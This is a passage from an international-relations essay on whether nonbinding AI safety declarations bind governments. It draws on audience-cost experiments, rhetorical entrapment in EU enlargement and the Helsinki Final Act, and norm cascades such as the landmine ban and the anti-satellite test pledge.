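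| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had done part of what it promised. People already disapproved of a government that had done nothing, and one that had met its target could answer its critics well. When a government had partly complied, people were unsure how to judge it, and criticism drew their attention to the shortfall.

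Without criticism, a government gained little extra approval by keeping the whole promise rather than part of it. The 5 percent cut raised approval by 47 points compared with inaction, and the full cut added only 9 more. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, full compliance raised approval by about 30 points more than partial compliance. An AI equivalent of the 5 percent cut might be a small testing institute with no access to the most important models. Voters could easily mistake it for a fulfilled promise unless someone told them otherwise.

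Governments can reduce the loss of approval, however, by how they respond. When the government in the story apologised and promised to do more, the loss for a 5 percent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. When it told other countries not to meddle, the loss was still 16 points. Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would keep accepting apologies if no action ever followed. *Strategies of Contestation*, which examines violations of agreements on torture, trade and chemical weapons, also finds that a government's response can soften the public reaction, but that its supporters' views on foreign policy limit which responses will work.

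### Why leaders may escape punishment

Outside experiments, audience costs are hard to find. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to commit themselves to a particular response. They preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without saying what they would do or when, because they were still learning how much risk the other side would accept.

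A leader who had made an ambiguous threat could argue that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, that a concession elsewhere had removed the need to respond, or that a minor measure such as a boycott had fulfilled the threat. Snyder and Borghard also found that publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matched earlier words. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public had usually favoured a hard line before the leader made any threat.

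Defenders of the theory can reply that the absence of punishment proves little, because leaders may avoid empty threats precisely because they fear punishment. That is a fair point about history, but it doesn't show that vague declarations constrain leaders, who have less to fear when their words are ambiguous. The better reply is that military crises are unusual. A leader facing a possible war has good reasons to keep every option open, whereas governments under the Paris Agreement have published numerical targets years in advance. Governments can make clear commitments about AI too, but at Bletchley they mostly chose not to.

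### When foreign criticism provokes defiance

Criticism from abroad can also strengthen a government at home. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in Public Seminar that shaming often provokes resistance and can make human rights abuses worse. In 2014 the American senator Ted Cruz introduced a resolution to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident. Some people in China responded by proposing to rename the American embassy's street in Beijing after Edward Snowden, who had leaked American surveillance secrets. Terman's research suggests that people often see foreign condemnation as a threat to their country's status, and that politicians can exploit this reaction.

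In the climate experiments, however, foreign criticism of a 5 percent cut lowered approval by 15 points among Republicans and 24 points among Democrats. In a further experiment with 2,878 participants, approval fell by 13 to 19 points whether the critics were allies, other countries or both. New Security Beat similarly concludes that leaders may persuade citizens to distrust foreign critics but will probably struggle to turn them against international climate norms.

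AI could fall somewhere between climate policy and human rights. An AI accident might harm people in many countries, which gives foreigners a reason to complain. But governments also treat AI as a source of economic and military power, so a rival's demand for more caution can look like an attempt to get ahead. The reaction may also depend on who hears the criticism. In an experiment with Chinese citizens, American criticism of China's COVID-19 policies had no effect on people who chose to read about it, but increased support for the Chinese government among people who would have preferred to read something else.

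*Does defiance work?* (2026) finds that defiance can also weaken foreign pressure on a government to comply. When a country has not yet joined an agreement, encouragement may work better than criticism. Egel (2025), in *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?*, found that praise increased public support for joining a security treaty, while shaming did not. Shaming may have failed because a country that has never made a promise cannot be accused of breaking it.

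### Audience costs in autocracies

Fearon expected democracies to send more credible signals because voters can remove their leaders. But many autocrats also depend on people who could remove them. Senior officials can act as an audience if they can organise without the leader finding out and if their own careers would survive a change at the top. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the Soviet secret police. His colleagues secured its support before they ousted him in 1964, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Stalin, by contrast, could have any official arrested or killed.

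A leader's vulnerability to punishment also makes promises more believable only if foreign governments can see it. In past military disputes, stable democracies signalled their resolve no better than most kinds of autocracy. They did better than regimes dominated by one person, some monarchies, and regimes too new or unstable for outsiders to judge.

China is hard to place. The Communist Party has collective bodies that could in principle discipline a leader, but Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands, and in 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms. The government also has considerable influence over what the public learns. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* identifies a free press and the rules for appointing and removing leaders as among the main determinants of a country's audience costs. A censored press lowers *q* because citizens may never hear about a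 breach.

Chinese citizens may still have opinions about their government's international obligations. Most research on shaming has concerned democracies, but *Does shaming make non-compliance with international court rulings costlier?* (2025) studies China. Even if Chinese leaders face little punishment for breaking their word, American promises might be more credible because voters could punish a president who broke them. Yet Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments did not interpret democratic threats as audience cost theory requires. Chinese officials might not believe that an American president would lose support for breaking an AI declaration, and they could well be right.

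### Would anyone punish a government for breaking an AI declaration?

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when their government breaks an AI declaration. In the closest work, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets affected opinion similarly in all four countries, although support for the weapons was higher in China. Publics in rival states may therefore respond alike to evidence of danger from AI, but the study did not involve any government promises.

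Polls showing support for international AI rules measure what people want their government to do. They do not measure audience costs, the extra disapproval a leader faces for promising to do something and then failing to do it. A proper test would compare reactions to the same policy with and without an earlier declaration. It could also vary whether the declaration set a deadline or used a phrase such as "as appropriate", and whether anyone reminded participants of it.

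That reminder could make a large difference. In the climate experiments, participants read about the pledge just before judging the government, and the main analysis of foreign criticism excluded people who had not understood the story. Tingley and Tomz acknowledge that the real effect depends on how many people hear about the criticism. If one voter in ten heard it and approval fell by 22 points in that group, overall approval would fall by only 2.2 points.

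Breaches are also harder to identify in AI than in climate policy. Governments publish figures for carbon emissions, but much of the evidence about dangerous AI capabilities stays inside companies and security agencies. The loose wording of the Bletchley and Seoul texts makes it even harder to tell whether a state has broken its promise.

Chaudoin's results give some reason to expect that voters would react to a breach if they noticed it. Participants without firm views reacted most to a broken agreement, and many people probably have less settled views on AI safety rules than on trade. But a government may find it easy to regain their support. Even an argument with no real content lowered approval by 7.6 points among those participants, though this was not statistically significant. A government could offer its own argument, perhaps that a rival was moving faster, and would not have to justify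 defying a court ruling or breaching international law.

Disapproval of one decision must also hurt the leader politically if it is to constrain them. Tingley and Tomz note that the effects might have been smaller if they had asked about particular politicians, because climate policy is only one of many things that affect a politician's popularity. The same is true of AI policy. A president who believed that abandoning a safety promise would secure a lasting military advantage might accept a much larger loss of approval than any of these experiments recorded.

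Legislators, AI researchers and officials in allied governments are more likely than voters to remember what a declaration promised. These groups are small, but an opposition politician or a journalist who takes up their complaint can raise *q* for everyone else. This is easiest when the breach can be described in one sentence, such as a government closing the AI safety institute it had promised to support. A government that has changed its mind can usually avoid such an obvious breach by leaving earlier declarations in place, doing little to carry them out, and declining to sign the next one, as the United States did in Paris in 2025.

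## Rhetorical entrapment: being held to one's own words

Other governments can hold a state to its earlier arguments through rhetorical entrapment, even when that state's voters take no interest. Schimmelfennig (2001) used the idea in *The Community Trap* to explain why the European Union agreed to admit the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe even though most members had reasons to keep them out.

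### How earlier words become a constraint

Schimmelfennig starts from a community of states with a standard of legitimacy, a set of shared values that members use to judge which aims and actions are proper. Every member professes these values in public, some because they believe in them and others because it is useful to appear to. In a particular dispute, though, each member pursues its own interests.

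A party too weak to win by bargaining can use what Schimmelfennig calls rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on norms, if the standard supports its case. It cites the values its opponents have professed and shames them by showing publicly that their conduct doesn't match. Opponents who believe in the values may feel ashamed. The rest worry about their standing and about whether anyone will listen the next time they appeal to the same values.

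So the opponents stop objecting. Schimmelfennig calls this silencing because they still dislike the policy. They may try to recover their losses in another negotiation.

Shaming only works on governments that are partly committed to the community, because a government that cared nothing for its standing would ignore it and one that always followed the shared values would never need it. The pressure comes mostly from other governments and officials, with voters playing little part. In the EU's case, public support for enlargement was low, and no government risked losing an election by opposing it.

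### The European Union's eastern enlargement

In the early 1990s, only three of the twelve members of the European Community (now the EU) wanted an early and firm commitment to admit the eastern European countries: Britain, Denmark and Germany. Germany expected more trade and a more stable neighbourhood, while Britain's Conservative government apparently hoped that a larger Community would integrate less deeply.

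The other nine had more to fear. The candidates' combined economies were about 3 percent of the size of the EU's, but their farms produced about 30 percent as much as the EU's farms. Farm subsidies and aid to poorer regions took up around 80 percent of the Community's budget, so Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland, which gained most from that money, stood to lose a lot of it. Estimates of how much the budget would have to grow under unchanged policies ranged from 20 percent to two thirds. France also worried that the new members would side with Germany.

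The candidates could not force the EU to admit them. Most of them did between 40 and 65 percent of their trade with the EU, while they accounted for no more than about 5 percent of its members' external trade. If they had closed their markets, they would have hurt themselves most. Germany could not credibly threaten to abandon its partners either, since it did 9 percent of its trade with the region and well over half with the rest of the EU. The supporters of enlargement also did not win over the opponents with compensation, because accession talks opened in March 1998, before anyone could calculate how much each member would gain or lose from the necessary budget reforms.

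At first the outcome matched this balance of power. The Community offered association agreements that gave limited access to its markets and no promise of membership, and it concluded the first of these in December 1991. Portugal blocked further concessions on textiles, and France blocked them on beef.

The candidates' best resource was what western leaders had already said. The Community's founding treaty allowed "any European state" to apply for membership, and for decades leaders had praised the idea of a united continent while Soviet control of the east made it impossible. After 1989 the new democracies took them at their word and asked why the Community, which had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons, now raised economic objections. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, complained of governments that made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday"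 and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

The opponents' silence is the main evidence that these arguments worked. The Commission, which drafts the Community's proposals, went beyond its instructions and added a statement to the association agreements that the agreements would help the candidates become members. No government formally objected. In June 1992 the Commission presented a report that treated accession almost as an agreed goal, and the national leaders simply attached it to their summit conclusions. A year later in Copenhagen, the leaders declared that the associated countries "shall become members". Governments barely argued over this aim, though they fought hard over minor trade concessions.

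The trap was hard to see because governments entered it in small steps. Suppose blocking enlargement is worth 10 to a government, and each public endorsement of enlargement adds 3 to the damage its reputation would suffer from blocking. The government would still gain from blocking after three endorsements but not after a fourth, even though each endorsement seemed minor. François Mitterrand, the French president, resisted an official Community commitment, but in 1991 his government signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia supporting their hopes of membership. Hungary's prime minister promptly announced, "I have confidence in the French President's word."

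However, silence is ambiguous evidence. Some leaders may have kept quiet because membership seemed distant and they could still veto it later, and Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he cannot show directly what moved them. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) note in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* that other scholars, including Christina Schneider and Milada Vachudova, doubt that material interests alone would have led only to association. Schimmelfennig's best evidence against these scholars is that the opponents committed themselves before they knew what compensation they would get.

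### Leaving the opponent without a reply

Another version of the theory does not rely on the community. In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson argue that a target gives way when it has no reply that its audience would accept. They divide an argument into a frame, which describes the situation, and the implications that supposedly follow from it. The target can dispute either, and is trapped only if the audience would reject both kinds of objection.

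Their main example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority in Israel whose men the state has conscripted since the 1950s. Druze leaders argued that citizens who did the same military service as Jews deserved the same rights. Jewish politicians had long described army service as the mark of a good citizen, so they could hardly reject the link between service and rights, and they struggled to explain why equal service should not bring equal treatment. Most Muslim and Christian Arab citizens did not serve, so they could not use this argument.

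Schimmelfennig's account applies only if the target cares about its place in the community. Krebs and Jackson think questions about motives cannot be answered, and advise scholars to study what people say, in what setting and to whom. On their view, a government indifferent to its fellow signatories could still get into difficulty in its own parliament, if parliament accepted the frame. The weakness of this approach is that scholars may be tempted to decide which replies an audience would have accepted only after seeing who won. A fair test would have to identify the available replies in advance.

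### How governments escape

A government accused of betraying its principles can play down the norm, reinterpret it, deny that it applies to the case, or attack the motives of whoever cites it. Citing a competing value is often more effective. France argued that admitting new members too soon would weaken European integration, which was also one of the Community's founding aims. This was a good answer to Britain, which did want to weaken integration, but a poor one to Germany and the Commission, which had always wanted both enlargement and closer union.

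Governments can also keep endorsing a norm while ignoring it in practice. In the 2024 debate on Schimmelfennig's theory, Sandra Lavenex calls this organised hypocrisy. Her example is EU governments that still affirm refugees' right to protection but invest heavily in measures that stop them from arriving to claim it. A government could treat AI safety similarly, praising international testing at every summit while doing little testing of its own.

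States escape rhetorical entrapment most completely when they stop caring about the community's opinion. Thomas Risse points to Hungary and Türkiye, which held up Sweden's entry into NATO despite appeals to the alliance's shared values. Both eventually gave way after deals that Risse calls "purely transactional". In December 2023 the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, dropped his threat to veto EU membership talks with Ukraine and left the room while the other leaders approved them. He did so as part of a deal in which the Commission released €10.2 billion in EU money that it had frozen over Hungary's record on the rule of law.

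Antoaneta Dimitrova concludes from such cases that entrapment works only on leaders who gain legitimacy at home, as well as abroad, by upholding the community's values. That could be a serious obstacle for AI safety, because a president who wins votes by promising to free AI companies from regulation may welcome complaints from foreign governments.

### Turkey, Ukraine and the record of vetoes

Turkey's attempt to join the EU is a harder test, because its size, relative poverty and mainly Muslim population provoked strong opposition. In December 2002 EU leaders promised to open negotiations "without delay" if they decided two years later that Turkey met their political criteria. Turkey then carried out major reforms, and in October 2004 the Commission reported that Turkey had sufficiently met the criteria. Talks opened a year later, even though the incoming German chancellor, Angela Merkel,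 opposed full membership.

Schimmelfennig saw this as another case of entrapment. Saatçioğlu (2012) disagrees in *The EU's "Rhetorical Entrapment" in Enlargement Reconsidered*, because the terms were harsher than any the EU had set for earlier candidates. Leaders described the talks as open-ended, with no guaranteed result, and allowed for permanent restrictions on the movement of Turkish workers and on Turkey's share of farm and regional funds. Saatçioğlu attributes these terms to bargaining over the cost of admitting Turkey, which the country's democratic reforms did not reduce.

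Both explanations fit part of the record. The promise to open talks included a date and a test, and the Commission could report whether Turkey had passed the test. The opponents gave way on opening talks. The EU had also said it would judge Turkey by the same criteria as other candidates, but this left room to argue about the terms of membership, and the opponents got much of what they wanted on those terms. In 2006 Turkey refused to admit ships and aircraft from Cyprus, despite having agreed to extend its customs union to the island. Turkey's supporters could not defend this and joined the opponents in freezing eight areas of the negotiations.

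Ulrich Sedelmeier tested the theory on eleven vetoes against countries trying to join the EU or NATO. If entrapment works, members should object only on grounds that the community accepts, unless they have drifted away from its values. Sedelmeier judged that three of the vetoes fitted this expectation, four contradicted it and four were unclear. Greece, for example, was a democracy in good standing when it blocked North Macedonia for about a decade over the country's name. Schimmelfennig replied that formal vetoes are rare because members usually raise their objections privately first. His point weakens Sedelmeier's test, but it makes the theory harder to check, since private objections leave little trace.

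The best recent evidence for rhetorical entrapment is Ukraine's EU candidacy. The EU had refused for years to offer Ukraine a path to membership, then made it a candidate within four months of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy argued that Ukrainians were fighting for European values, and EU leaders soon repeated this as a reason for enlargement. Fear of Russia alone does not explain why the EU chose this response, because, as Dimitrova notes, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine a great deal of help without making any such offer.

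### How well the AI summits meet the conditions

Entrapment depends on a strong community, so the theory predicts less of it in global or technical organisations than in regional ones that try to build a common identity. EU governments see themselves as members of a club of democracies and would be embarrassed to seem otherwise. The Bletchley signatories include the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, which share no comparable identity, so a state loses little by becoming known as a poor member of the group. Entrapment is more likely among the leaders who agreed the Seoul Declaration, since most represent allied democracies that already rely on one another's goodwill.

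Frequent contact over a long period also helps, because it makes inconsistency easier to notice and more damaging. EU ministers and officials meet constantly and expect to do so for decades. The four AI summits up to February 2026 were months apart, each with a different host and a somewhat different agenda. The same governments meet far more often in the G7 and the United Nations, where a reputation for breaking AI promises could also hurt them, though it would be one grievance among many. The summits also have nothing like the European Commission, whose reports gave Turkey's supporters an authoritative finding to cite.

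Governments can shame one another more easily over issues that define their community. A dispute about who may join the EU is partly about what the EU is for, but few people would say that of a dispute about fishing quotas. For most governments, AI safety is probably more like fishing quotas. Britain is a partial exception, because it presented itself as a leader on AI safety when it hosted the first summit, and critics can use that against it. The shared-risk framing may also make shaming easier by making AI safety seem more than a technical matter.

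The AI declarations are weakest on determinacy, which is how clearly a rule states what it requires. The EU told candidate countries to become stable democracies with market economies and to adopt its laws. These criteria left room for judgement, but a military coup would plainly have violated them. The phrase "as appropriate" in the Bletchley Declaration sets no such clear limit.

On this evidence, the full Bletchley group is unlikely to trap a reluctant major power. Entrapment is more plausible among close allies who have repeated a specific promise to one another.

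### The Helsinki Final Act

The strongest case of a nonbinding text being used against its signatories is the Helsinki Final Act, which thirty-five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed on 1 August 1975. These states barely formed a community. The Soviet government wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and accepted language on human rights in return. Reviewing a later book on the subject, LeBlanc (2002) observed that the signatories had affirmed both human rights and non-intervention in one another's internal affairs, which seemed to conflict, and that most people at the time assumed non-intervention would prevail. The Soviet Union could therefore cite a competing norm from the same document.

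Soviet citizens used the text anyway. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to monitor their government's compliance, and activists elsewhere in the Soviet Union soon formed similar groups. In January 1977 Czechoslovak critics of the regime published Charter 77, which also cited the Final Act. The signatories had agreed to hold follow-up meetings, starting in Belgrade later that year, where Western delegations raised the treatment of these activists.

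Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Final Act changed the agenda between East and West, gave opposition movements a common platform and contributed directly to the fall of communism. Its effect differed from the silencing seen in the EU. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in February 1977 and had crushed his group by 1982. The Final Act mattered because it gave the government's critics, at home and abroad, a standard that the government itself had signed.

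How much this contributed to the events of 1989 is open to dispute. The Soviet economy was stagnating under heavy military spending, and Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send troops to rescue allied regimes, although his predecessors had done so in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. A different Soviet leader might have crushed the protests despite the Final Act. Organised dissent also had other sources. Soviet activists began demanding that the state obey its own constitution in the 1960s, before the accord, and Poland's Solidarity grew out of strikes over food prices in 1980. Charter 77 also relied on two United Nations human rights treaties, which had become binding on Czechoslovakia in 1976, so its influence was not due to a nonbinding text alone.

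Thomas's account is consistent with much of this, because Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and Western governments had made respect for human rights a condition. But the evidence that the Final Act brought down communist governments is much weaker than the evidence for its more modest effects. It gave scattered critics a shared standard and regular occasions to invoke it, and it probably made repression more damaging to the governments that used it.

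The comparison is discouraging for the AI declarations. The people whom the Soviet government had imprisoned or forbidden to emigrate were identifiable and had families, so their supporters had a strong reason to keep citing the text. The possible victims of a future AI disaster cannot organise in the same way. Until a serious accident happens, the Bletchley Declaration will be cited mostly by researchers, campaigners and governments that feel at risk.

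### Citing Bletchley against a signatory

Suppose a country that signed the Bletchley Declaration discovers that a model from one of its leading AI companies gives dangerous help with biological weapons. It tells its testing institute not to share the result abroad, and the company keeps selling the model in other countries. Kenya, which also signed, has no comparable capacity to test such models. It could cite the signatories' agreement that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation. In Krebs and Jackson's terms, the frame is that the danger crosses borders, and the implication is that countries that discover it should tell the others.

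The target would have trouble rejecting the frame because it accepted those words in 2023. If it also restricts exports of advanced AI chips for security reasons, it already treats foreign use of AI as a danger to itself. It could attack Kenya's motives, but Kenya has an obvious interest in the safety of products sold to its citizens. Attacking China's motives would work much better, because the target could claim that a military rival wanted the test results for its own weapons programme.

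The target's best option is to dispute the implication. It could reply that it does cooperate, but a detailed report might teach terrorists how to misuse the model, and the signatories recognised that national approaches may differ. This reply is persuasive because it is partly true, as nothing in the Bletchley text requires a government to share a particular result with a particular country.

Kenya could respond by narrowing its request to a warning that a model on sale in Kenya had failed a safety test, with no technical details. The argument about terrorists would then be much weaker. Support from Japan or the EU would also help, since the target would find it hard to dismiss its own allies as hostile. The target might then cite commercial confidentiality or call the finding preliminary, but both excuses would look bad if the model later caused harm.

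Kenya and its supporters might do better still to raise the matter before a dangerous model appears. They could propose a sentence for the next summit declaration in which governments agree to warn one another when a model on sale abroad fails a serious safety test. It would look like a small addition to what governments had already accepted, much as each step towards enlargement did in the 1990s. A government that expected to withhold such results would have good reason to object then, because after signing it would have far fewer ways to defend withholding them.

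## Norm cascades: how an expectation spreads from a few states to most

Rhetorical entrapment works only on governments that have publicly committed themselves, but a norm can influence a government that never signed anything if enough others come to expect certain behaviour of any respectable state. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed a three-stage model of how such expectations spread, called the norm life cycle.

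### The life cycle of a norm

| Stage | Who acts | Motives | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners, then a few sympathetic governments | Empathy, belief in the cause | Persuasion, through campaign groups or existing international bodies |
| Cascade | Governments that have adopted the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Praise, criticism, incentives, monitoring |
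| Internalisation | Officials, lawyers, other professionals | Habit, conformity | Law, training, routine procedures |

Finnemore and Sikkink call the campaigners norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues wanted armies to treat the wounded and medical staff as neutral, at a time when commanders regarded captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war. After governments agreed to the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped them teach the new rules to soldiers and publicised violations. Few people now argue whether medics deserve protection, which is typical of the last stage.

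At first, governments seldom adopt a norm without strong pressure from their own citizens. The second stage begins at a tipping point, after which many adopt it without any such pressure, because they want to belong among respectable states and their leaders want others to think well of them. Foreign approval also helps a government at home, since citizens judge their government partly by comparing it with those of other countries.

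Women's suffrage spread slowly at first and then much faster. It took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930, for twenty states to adopt it. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Twenty was about a third of all states in 1930, and Finnemore and Sikkink concluded that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. They based this on a small number of cases and acknowledged that nobody had a theory to explain it. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64, more than twice the number of countries at Bletchley.

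Many norms never get that far. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, with much less success. One explanation is that norms spread most easily when they promise legal equality or protect vulnerable people from physical harm, especially if the link between cause and harm is short. Clear, specific rules also spread more easily. AI safety norms are at a disadvantage in both respects. A company that skips a safety test might contribute to a disaster, but only through a long chain of events, and the declarations are far from specific.

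### Why a single state can stop a cascade

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) offers a way to explain tipping, with a riot as its main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose ten states are deciding whether to require safety tests for advanced AI models. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other states that must adopt the rule before it will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The state with a threshold of 0 adopts the rule first. The state with a threshold of 1 then follows, which makes two adopters, enough for the state with a threshold of 2. This continues until all ten have adopted the rule.

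If the second state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but adoption stops at one state. The first state still acts, but every other state is waiting for at least two adopters.

To find the outcome for any group, let *F*(*n*) be the number of states with a threshold of *n* or lower. If *n* states have adopted the rule in one round, *F*(*n*) will have adopted it by the next, and adoption stops when *F*(*n*) = *n*. *F*(1) is 2 in the original group, so adoption continues, but it is 1 in the altered group, so adoption stops at one state. *F*(2) is 3 in both groups, so if a diplomat persuaded one of the hesitant states in the altered group to act early, the other eight would follow without further persuasion.

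Granovetter warned against inferring people's attitudes from what their group does. The nine states that did nothing in the altered group were almost as willing to join as the nine that joined in the original one. Even a norm that every state adopts may have reluctant supporters, since the last state joined only after all the others had. Whether an AI declaration stalls or spreads is therefore weak evidence of what governments think of safety rules.

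The model rests on the assumption that a rule becomes more attractive as more states adopt it. This is plausible for a rule that requires little sacrifice, such as warning other governments about a dangerous model, but doubtful for one that slows AI development. As more states slow down, the others may gain more by racing ahead, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When counting states misleads

Granovetter's basic model also counts everyone equally, but a norm may be unable to achieve its purpose without a few critical states. Suppose two of the ten states have 90 percent of the computing power used to train frontier AI. If the other eight adopt the testing rule, the norm has the support of 80 percent of states, far beyond the one-third mark. But it covers only 10 percent of the computing power, so it hardly makes the world any safer.

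A critical state may also care more about what one particular rival does than about how many states have adopted the rule. If the United States will adopt it only after China does, and China only after the United States, neither will move even if every other country adopts it. They would have to commit at the same time. This is one reason having both of them at Bletchley mattered more than having several dozen more countries without AI companies.

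Moral standing can make a state influential too. South Africa's support for a landmine ban under Nelson Mandela strongly influenced other African governments. A respected country without advanced AI could similarly help a safety norm spread, but its restraint would not make up for the absence of a country that builds the most capable models.

### The landmine ban

By the mid-1990s, UN talks had produced only modest limits on antipersonnel mines, because every participating state had to agree. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in October 1992, wanted a complete ban. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

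By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of all states, supported a ban on antipersonnel mines. Britain and France, which both produced mines, backed it in the middle of that year. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Its members must never use, make or transfer the mines, and they have four years to destroy their stocks. By late 2025 the treaty had 166 members, 94 of which had destroyed a combined total of more than 55 million mines, according to the campaign's annual survey, Landmine Monitor (2025).

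Since the Mine Ban Treaty is legally binding, its members' behaviour reveals little about what a nonbinding declaration can do. States that never joined are a better comparison, because any restraint they showed was voluntary. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States, which never joined, used banned mines in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. It also supplied no banned mines to other countries until 2024. Landmine Monitor lists twelve non-members that make mines or have not ruled out making them, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making any.

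American officials kept explaining why the United States could not join the Mine Ban Treaty, usually by saying that it needed mines to defend South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink regard such explanations as evidence of a norm, since a government has no reason to justify conduct that nobody thinks is wrong.

The treaty does not fully explain this restraint. The United States imposed a moratorium on exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty was signed in Ottawa. Restraint was also easier for the United States because it had many other weapons and seldom had to defend territory against an invading army. The norm probably strengthened an existing reluctance by making any new use more embarrassing.

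### The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests

A more recent case involves a promise as informal as the AI declarations. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. On 18 April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth and invited other countries to do the same.

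Canada made the pledge in May and New Zealand in July. Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and France followed by the end of November. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling on all states to join them.

| Measure of support | States |
|---|---|
| Voted for the UN resolution, December 2022 | 155 of 193 |
| Had made the pledge by the end of 2023 | 37 of 193 |
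| Had made the pledge, among states that had carried out such a test | 1 of 4 |

Only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever destroyed a satellite this way. Russia and China voted against the resolution, India abstained, and none of the three had made the pledge by the end of 2023. The 36 countries that joined the United States in making the pledge had never destroyed a satellite this way, so they did not have to change their behavior.

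The promise was much better designed than the Bletchley Declaration. It prohibits one specific act, and a breach would be obvious because many countries can track the debris. This clarity did not persuade the states whose restraint mattered most, and may even have put them off, because a clear promise is harder to evade.

No state is known to have carried out a destructive test of this kind between the pledge and the end of 2024. But these tests were already rare, with eleven years between the American test in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019, so less than three years without one is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect.

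### How cascades fail

Organised opposition can stop a norm from spreading. In 2016 the political scientist Alan Bloomfield called those who defend existing arrangements against campaigners for change "norm antipreneurs". They often have the advantage because they need only prevent a decision. They can insist on consensus, question the evidence and leave the campaigners to prove that a new rule is necessary. Opponents may also promote an alternative. Russia and China continued to argue for their own draft treaty on weapons in space, objecting that the anti-satellite pledge covered only one kind of test and left countries free to keep the weapons.

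Axworthy overcame the opponents of a landmine ban by leaving the forum where they had a veto. That worked because a ban could save many lives even without the largest military powers. The same approach would be harder to use for AI, because a treaty without the reluctant countries might exclude most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

Governments can also change a norm as they adopt it. Amitav Acharya studied how Southeast Asian governments responded to foreign ideas about regional security, and found that they accepted ideas they could adapt to their principle of non-interference and resisted the rest. Adapting a norm helps it spread but may remove its demanding parts. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) warns of states that interpret a norm so broadly that it permits almost anything. "AI safety" is easy to stretch this way. One government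 might use the phrase to mean keeping advanced models under human control, and another to mean stopping chatbots from criticising the authorities.

Even a well-established norm can weaken after open violations. Russia, which never joined the landmine treaty, has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) records that all five gave formal notice that summer. The last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Ukraine could not legally withdraw while at war, so it declared the treaty suspended, but the other members refused to accept the suspension.

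The United States also loosened its restrictions on mines. President Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024 as a "limited exception" to his own policy. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a new policy that removed geographical limits on American forces' use of mines. Abramson adds that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

All five countries that withdrew border Russia and may have been reacting to the same threat more than to one another, so the withdrawals may not be the reverse cascade they resemble. No country elsewhere has withdrawn, and Global Rift put the treaty's membership at 162 in December 2026. The norm has lasted among states that see little need for mines, but not where governments thought mines might stop an invasion. This is a bad sign for AI safety, because the governments whose restraint matters most are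 also those with the most to gain from advanced AI. An AI declaration would also be easier to abandon, since leaving it doesn't require the six months' notice that the landmine treaty does.

New norms also compete with existing ones. The main rival to AI safety is the belief that a responsible government should win the AI race, or at least adopt AI quickly so that its citizens don't fall behind. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. Governments have an interest in winning, but winning becomes a norm when leaders present it as a duty, for instance by arguing that democracies must stay ahead of dictatorships. This norm can cascade just as a safety norm can, since every government that hurries makes caution look more negligent in other countries. It also has richer supporters, because AI companies and their investors profit from rapid adoption.

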